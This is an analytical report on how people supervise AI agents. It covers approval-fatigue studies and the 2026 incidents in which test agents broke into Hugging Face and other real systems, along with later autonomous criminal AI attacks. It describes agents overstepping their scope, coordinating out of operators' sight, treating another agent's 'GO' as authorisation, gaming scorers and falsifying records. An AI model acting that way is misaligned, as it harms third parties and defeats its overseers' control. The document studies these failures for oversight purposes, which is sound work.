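Few of these difficulties are new. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestions too readily. It leads people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag (summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026).

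Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts miss many. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant gave deliberately wrong assessments of some breast scans. On those scans, the accuracy of radiologists with little or moderate experience fell from about 80 percent to 22 percent, and that of very experienced radiologists fell to 45 percent.

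Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. This works for reading a scan but is hard to apply to an agent, because its user has usually handed over the work to avoid making those decisions.

### How often users approve, interrupt or stop an agent

The largest field study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), draws on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October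 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic interprets this as users no longer approving each action and instead watching and stepping in when needed. But it acknowledges that experienced users may instead be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. Users commonly interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32 percent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, so a high interruption rate is weak evidence that users are watching for danger.

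*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent Stanford study of almost 18,000 coding sessions collected from volunteers, found a similar habit of correcting work afterwards. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back in another 45.7 percent, mostly by correcting its work or reporting a failure. Such pushback comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

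People also supervise agents less as tasks become more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of the simplest actions involved a person in some way, compared with 67 percent of actions on complex tasks, such as finding zero-days. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate may not mean that users are rubber-stamping. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of its 720 requests, or 99 percent. The same Claude Code users rejected 39 percent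 of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People seem to engage more with a plan than with repeated requests to run commands, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

Frequent refusals don't prove good judgement either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those trials.

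### Experiments in which the agent was wrong

Researchers have to plant errors to find out what people miss. Anthropic's August article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. People call this decline approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

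Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, auto mode, which blocked 89 percent. The published totals imply this overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding human approval to the check would have helped little. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmation doesn't work but pointed out that the automated check still let 11 percent through. Anthropic was also promoting the product that won the comparison, and the testers were not protecting their own code.

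Yan found much better supervision among 113 people from outside the software industry. They oversaw an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved or rejected each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the actions that overreached and let through 94 percent of the necessary ones.

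Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach.

Several differences could explain the gap between 60 percent and 13.6 percent. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, each in plain language, and had no other work to do. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and had to interpret technical commands. Effort also mattered in an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work.

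*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check finished work. Thirty-six programmers used a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the basic checks, but the programmers knew that those checks did not cover everything. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

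Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners caught 17 percent of the faults and advanced programmers caught 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Each task involved a single function, whereas the espionage operators spent two to ten minutes on a break-in that had taken their agent one to four hours.

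Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes supervisors more careful only for a short time.

### Results from cybersecurity

The experiments above come from programming and office tasks. The best evidence from security work is a Microsoft trial described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. Some saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group did not. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono attached false verdicts to some of them.

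When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 percent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 percent of the control group. When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups did about equally well. The analysts had learned beforehand that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct 80 percent of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95 percent of the time, so they had reason to trust the "not malicious" verdicts more.

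Trusting the agent also helped analysts with most emails. Analysts with the agent correctly cleared 86 percent of the harmless emails it had cleared, against 65 percent in the control group. In a queue with 19 such emails and one wrongly cleared attack, they would raise about four fewer false alarms and miss about 0.3 more attacks. Whether this is better overall depends on how much harm a missed attack does. Bono concludes that analysts should not review the cleared emails at all, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. But then nobody would catch the errors that 54 percent of analysts still caught.

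Security staff do not always defer to AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students read reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and tended to disagree with the recommendation when it was labeled as coming from an AI. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), some participants abandoned a correct answer because the AI was confidently wrong, and others ignored good advice because it sounded unsure. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) named over-reliance as a central concern, but their concern doesn't show how often it happens.

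All these security studies concern advice to defenders. No participant supervised an agent that was breaking into a network, so any estimate of what such a supervisor would miss has to be extrapolated from the programming experiments.

### Do approvals prevent errors or assign blame?

Yan's 60 percent is good evidence that approval points can prevent errors. Reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study from the legal field, caught most of the AI's incorrect recommendations but followed some. Even in Anthropic's experiment, 143 people refused the dangerous command. The test environment would never have run the command, but in real work a refusal could prevent damage if nothing else had checked it.

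The opposing view is that approval mainly decides who takes the blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an argument that the human overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge", responsible for failures they could not realistically prevent. The evidence is indirect, since none of these studies measured whom an employer or a court blamed, but Yan's results show how this could happen. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under user-written rules, 133 had a person's approval, and a log would record those as the user's decisions. User review also contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

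The two views are compatible. An approval point can catch some errors and make the reviewer answerable for the rest. That is fair only if the reviewer had a real chance of catching them, and more requests can reduce that chance. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending them more actions can make the outcome less safe. This result doesn't come from an experiment on people, but the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study is consistent with it.

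Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action an agent takes. The company benefits when its agents work without interruption, but the evidence supports this argument. That evidence doesn't justify removing approvals for the few actions that could do serious damage, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Supervising an authorised test

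The person running an authorised security test can normally stop it, but may lack time and a clear view of the agent's work. They can partly make up for this by setting the rules beforehand, when nobody is in a hurry.

Written permission should come from the owner of the systems and cover the dates, the methods and the use of an AI agent. Telling the model that the work is authorised doesn't prove that it is, since the extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 case made the same claim.

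The tester should configure the network to block connections to any system outside the agreed scope, because listing the permitted systems in the agent's instructions doesn't stop it from connecting to others. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent, whose sandbox limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. Without such limits, an authorised test can reach somebody else's system, as happened later in 2026.

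Forbidden actions might include deleting data, interrupting a service or copying customers' records. Yan's participants often approved overreach when the assistant asked, so blocking these actions outright is safer. Anthropic's auto mode has a category of "hard denies", which it is designed never to approve. But such a block depends on software recognising the action. When Yan simulated rules that banned whole categories of action, the classifier failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in those categories. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete anything is a useful second barrier.

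A separate system should record the agent's commands and connections in a log that the agent cannot alter. The tester can then check the agent's report against the log, and the client has evidence if something breaks.

Stop conditions are events that end the test without debate, such as contact with an unlisted system, a service starting to fail or the loss of the record. Repeated refusals of the agent's actions are another sensible trigger. OpenAI's automated reviewer stops the agent after repeated denials, and Anthropic's returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way to reach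 the same goal. A tester should therefore count attempts at the same forbidden goal, even when the commands differ.

A person still has to approve a few of the agent's actions, such as using a password it has found. Each request should specify the system, the likely effect and whether anyone can reverse it. The tester also needs a way to cut the agent's access to the client's network, because a program the agent has started there may keep running after the model is stopped.

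## July to October 2026: authorised tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on practice targets broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No attacker had directed them. OpenAI's staff had set the tasks and could end the test, but they learned that their agents were involved only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

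### Why some safeguards were off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk hacking, because testing a blocked model would have revealed little about its underlying ability.

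That made isolation the main protection. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but could install software from a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. People launched the runs, and the agents then worked by themselves. OpenAI had also left out its coding agent's automated reviewer. The staff were on the loop at best, because they could stop a run only if an alert reached them and they understood it.

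METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, led an outside inquiry into the attacking agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95 percent of them used one research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The other agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards.

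Many of the exercises may have had no proper solution, in which case an agent that kept working on them could succeed only by cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93 percent of the ones that the agents later discussed with one another.

### What staff saw, and when

The agents had been misusing the shared service for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The table combines OpenAI's two accounts of the incident.

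| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Left messages for one another in the shared service, then used it to reach the internet | In late May, one team saw an agent doing both |
| June 26 and 27 | Took administrator control of the service | An alert led responders to the test; on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
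| July 8 to 13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not know about the break-in |
| July 16 and 17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 to 21 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests; they made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it on July 21 |

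The June 27 decision to let the run continue is the hardest to excuse. Responders had already traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and found agents using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Since this was a hacking test, hacking may have looked like the expected result. OpenAI's report does not explain the advice to continue.

A week later, what some staff already knew did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those leaders were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. The responders revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route to administrator control, but did not address the agent behaviour that had broken the service. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, but only as a side effect. The tests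 resumed on July 7, and a few minutes after midnight on July 8 an agent reached the internet again.

### From a message board to a break-in

Later on July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise set up a new message board and asked for help. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used this board by the end of July 13. OpenAI had meant all of them to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

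On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials already exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and then to run their own commands there. By early July 12, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

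OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents looking for solutions to their exercises. METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already obtained the correct flag by cheating but expected the scorer to reject it unless they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this. These agents could have passed by submitting the flag, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

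Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused for approval before running commands on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, calling the message "GO authorization" in its reasoning. A few others refused to take part and called the activity unethical.

### How the attack ended

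OpenAI's staff did not end the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped around the start of July 12, but could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

Hugging Face's responders had trouble getting AI to help them investigate the attacking agents, which had run with safeguards off. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

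OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's internal network and gave no sign that Hugging Face was involved. OpenAI staff connected the agents to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. They made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that the company had already replaced two of them.

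OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29.

### What a person could have stopped

Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during these tests. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, for signs of misconduct, and used it on most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs. The company estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

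Staff did see other signs but let the work continue. They could have prevented the attack by stopping the tests in late May, on June 27 or after the outage of July 4. They did not have to make any of these decisions within minutes. When the staff involved made the last one, three days before the agents regained internet access, they had clear evidence that agents had taken over an internal system.

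Some of the agents' actions were too fast for anyone to stop. They sent about nine messages a minute on average, far more than a person could read carefully. On July 11, agents obtained the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server three minutes after uploading the file that extracted it. They posted the stolen credentials for other agents 26 minutes later. An alert at the moment of the theft would probably have come too late to prevent it.

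But almost 13 hours passed between that theft and the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers. Someone who was alerted in time and had a reliable way to stop the agents could have prevented most of the damage. The missing monitoring and the decisions to carry on therefore explain more of the failure than speed does.

### OpenAI's lessons and changes

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity. In later checks, its classifiers marked the risky ExploitGym work as unsafe, and its automated reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI also found that giving agents the scaffolding and instructions of a commercial product could reduce the rate at which they compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

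The claim is plausible. METR did not investigate it, but thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. However, OpenAI describes some of these results as preliminary. It had also improved its chain-of-thought monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may recognise this attack but miss a different one.

A test of a model's full ability also has to run without the classifiers, but monitoring and isolation can stay on without lowering the score. The stronger criticism of OpenAI is therefore that it ran the test without its existing monitoring and relied on isolation that the agents had already defeated.

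OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff let the June 27 test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, unresolved doubt would be enough reason to stop it, though an hour could still pass between detection and the pause.

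The company has also blocked high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and is adding independent layers of isolation. It is building a tool to halt every run of a particular test at once, and it plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Changes to training are meant to make models report a broken task or stop safely when they cannot finish, and distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

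OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither had stopped development.

### An overzealous search for answers, or a loss of control?

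One reading is that the agents were only doing their job too zealously. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observes that the models seemed to focus on their assigned tests and did not pursue independent goals. OpenAI's technical report likewise calls the intrusion a by-product of attempts to solve the exercises. If this reading is right, better exercises and stronger isolation would fix most of the problem.

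OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. METR's evidence weakens the reassuring view. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and many discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways round it. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical.

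Some agents had stopped working on their own exercises and took part in experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help other agents cheat. At least 20 percent of the agents whose records METR examined were interested in falsifying those records, and about 7 percent did so in small trials. Their stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found no case in which they reasoned about deceiving people. This is somewhat reassuring, but anyone investigating the incident has to rely on the same records.

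The two readings are more compatible than they seem. The agents' goals came from the test, and there is little evidence that they pursued anything unrelated to it. But operators can lose control of agents that have no independent goals. For nearly two weeks after July 8, hundreds of agents trying to pass the test did things their operators had not approved and did not know about, and the agents' purpose made little difference to Hugging Face.

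### How much the outside investigation could establish

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and reported gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 agent records and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis, but METR accepted no payment.

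The investigators' visit was so short that they had to rely on AI to read most of the material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but acknowledged that they might have missed it. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.

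The investigation's scope is a more serious limitation. OpenAI confined it to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own research systems. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled the incident and whether similar incidents had happened before. The investigators could therefore examine the agents' behaviour in detail but not the conduct of the people supervising them, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the June 27 decision.

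OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from omissions marked in the text. One marked omission concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. METR also acknowledged that it made some decisions about the draft partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

These limits do not make METR's findings about the agents wrong, and because METR disclosed them, readers can judge the findings more easily. Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for a METR investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, lasting eight weeks with an option to extend. Anthropic said METR would have access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information with METR.

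### Three more cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed them until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not detected the activity either.

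Anthropic had told these agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

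The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility, convinced itself otherwise and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into its target, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but three different situations are too few to show a trend.

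Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By September it was more critical of the models, and its reassessment identified "biased reasoning", meaning that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

Occasional checks by a person would probably have missed these cases. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one of the six. Checking the network connection before the tests would have been much easier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a new classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This removes the delay that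 OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows, but it works only if the classifier recognises what the agent is doing.

### A false police tip

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, concerned more ordinary work. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed token or fee requirements for accessing data, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

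In the best-known case, staff had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7.

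Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its AI models had submitted to police through a form. In *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, Landymore (2026) reports that police complained that nobody had informed them for months. A spam filter, rather than Anthropic's supervision, kept the tip from wasting an investigator's time.

Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July. That seems right about the damage, but Anthropic attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. OpenAI had identified much the same tendency in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on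 a government website but submitted them anyway. An approval point in the scaffolding would have prevented the submission.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). If the block works, an agent in such a test can no longer send a form to a real police force. However, the tests are less realistic, because a model may behave differently on a copy of the web. The block also does not cover the everyday work that Anthropic's staff give to Claude, where some of the unintended actions took place.

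## By November 2026: attacks that ran without human approval

OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents attacked real organisations without anyone intending it. Over the same months, criminals and spies were deliberately handing more of their work to AI agents. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, human operators had approved each serious step. In November 2026, Google reported attackers whose system could break into websites without human approval.

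### Google's findings in May and September

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. An exploit is a program or method that uses a software flaw to break in. This one bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after the password, on a popular tool for managing computer systems. The attacker still needed a valid password. Well-known cybercriminals had teamed up to use the exploit against many organisations at once. Google worked with the tool's developer on the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

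People planned the attack, but Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence is stronger for the writing, because the code had long explanatory notes, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity score. The argument that AI also found the flaw rests partly on the fact that the developer had built a mistaken assumption into the tool's logic. Language models are good at spotting such mistakes, which traditional scanners tend to miss. But a skilled person could also have found the flaw, then asked an AI model to write the exploit.

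Google's next report, in September, described a much faster operation. Attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials, all in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. People still directed such agents, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous real attack.

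### What people still did in Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's September report on misuse shows how unevenly attackers had given up control.

| Attackers | What AI did with little or no direction | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian espionage group with more than 20 target organisations | Checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it until they did not | Directed the intrusions and refined the automated workflows |
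| Chinese-speaking spies with about 50 target organisations | Looked for unknown flaws in security products and studied foreign government networks, partly while the operators were away | Developed the workflows, used the results and did hands-on work against victims in China |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Explored victims' systems, wrote programs and collected data | Set general goals, such as retrieving data from a long list of targets |
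| A Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Tested web applications for flaws and used any it found to break in | Set the scope for each target |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how a typical attacker works, but they do show how much "human direction" can vary. The Russian group's operators directed intrusions and maintained the machinery. In the ShinyHunters cases, the operators often did not understand the systems their agents had entered and left the details to the AI. Requiring their approval would have added little, because they could not have judged whether the next step made sense.

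These attackers moved quickly while leaving the details to AI. In one case, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,000 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

According to Anthropic, shortages of working exploits and of skilled people to use them had historically limited the scale of hacking. The Chinese-speaking group had eased both shortages. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and two of its operators were undergraduates.

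### The system Google found in November

On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, summarised the finding as an attack run by AI with no human in the loop at any stage.

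Google had found a server that the attackers had left exposed to the internet. It held a system of several AI agents that continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, or security fix, looking for clues to what had been wrong. The agents then wrote an exploit for the flaw and launched it at websites that might not have installed the patch yet. The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access.

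Before the attacks, somebody built or installed the system, set up the server, connected the system to several AI models and allowed it to launch exploits by itself. The configuration file had comments in Russian showing where to enter the access keys for the models. Somebody probably chose the victims too, since the stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a comment that calls the system a "pilot", which suggests its owners were still trying it out.

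"No human in the loop" describes the break-in fairly, because the system did not wait for approval. An operator could still have been on the loop, watching the system as it ran, but a configuration file can't show whether anyone was.

The evidence is also weaker for what happened after a break-in. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This covers finding a flaw and using it to get in, but an intruder usually goes on to explore the network and steal data. A person could have started the scripts for those steps by hand. Otto also doesn't say how many organisations the system entered on its own.

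### Was it the first?

In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a more careful claim than the headlines did. She called the hacks "the first example that we identified" of attackers using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations.

The qualification matters because there were earlier attacks with no human approval. The criminal in Anthropic's September report who attacked AI companies also used agents to test and break into live web applications without supervision. Anthropic had disrupted all the activity in that report by August. Those agents ran familiar kinds of test, whereas the system Google found could work out a new exploit from a patch, so Google may still be right about the full sequence. OpenAI's test agents also broke into Hugging Face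 in July without anyone's approval. That was not a criminal operation, but Hugging Face faced much the same problem as the victim of one.

Google found this case because somebody had left a server exposed. More careful attackers may have done the same thing some months earlier without anyone noticing, so "first" means only the first case that Google has seen.

Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. On the day Google published the finding, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented the company's AI security product as a defence against autonomous attacks. That is a reason to be wary of grand descriptions, but little reason to doubt Google's account of what was on the server.

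### When the operator no longer sets the pace

Removing the operator makes a single attack only slightly faster, since human review took little of the time in Anthropic's examples from the 2025 espionage campaign. It has a larger effect on how many attacks can run at once, and when. The campaign's operators worked office hours, about 45 hours a week, while a system that needs no approval can run all 168 hours.

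Of the factors in Murray and colleagues' risk models, the number of attempts changes most. Their simulated experts had expected AI to raise this number only slightly, partly because somebody had to check the AI's output, a reason that no longer applies if nobody checks. The chance of success may fall because nobody corrects the agent's mistakes, but the total harm can still rise. To use invented figures, a supervised group that makes 200 attempts and succeeds in 6 percent of them carries out 12 successful attacks, while an unattended system that makes 5,000 attempts and succeeds in only 0.5 percent carries out 25.

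Hallucinations therefore protect victims less than they did in 2025. An unattended system that invents a password wastes only a little computing time, though trying it may still set off an alarm.

The cost of computing also limits attacks and helps explain why attackers steal access to AI. SecurityBrief US describes one intruder who switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account and requested more computing power for them. People still have to negotiate ransoms and decide what a stolen document is worth, so attacks that need little work afterwards, such as stealing passwords for resale, can grow the most. Information Age reports that by August attackers had used language models to test known flaws in the print management software PaperCut, compile lists of targets and attack hundreds of organisations.

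Some familiar defences depend on attackers being slow. A company that installs patches once a month assumes that few attackers will write an exploit and find the company within that month. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that a patch is public as soon as it is released but protects only those who have installed it. If an attacker's system reads every patch and acts on it at once, even a few days' delay becomes much riskier. Waiting until morning to review security alarms becomes riskier too. Defenders will have to automate some responses, such as installing urgent patches or disconnecting a suspicious machine, and accept that these will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

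### What the zero-day counts can show

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI probably contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't show how much, because it covers every flaw that attackers used before the vendor knew about it, regardless of how they found it.

Investigators have to examine each exploit, as Google did in May, to tell whether AI was involved, and even then they may learn only who wrote the code. The count also includes only flaws that someone has caught attackers using, so it can rise because defenders are looking harder. August is only one month, and a single group with several unknown flaws could account for much of the increase.

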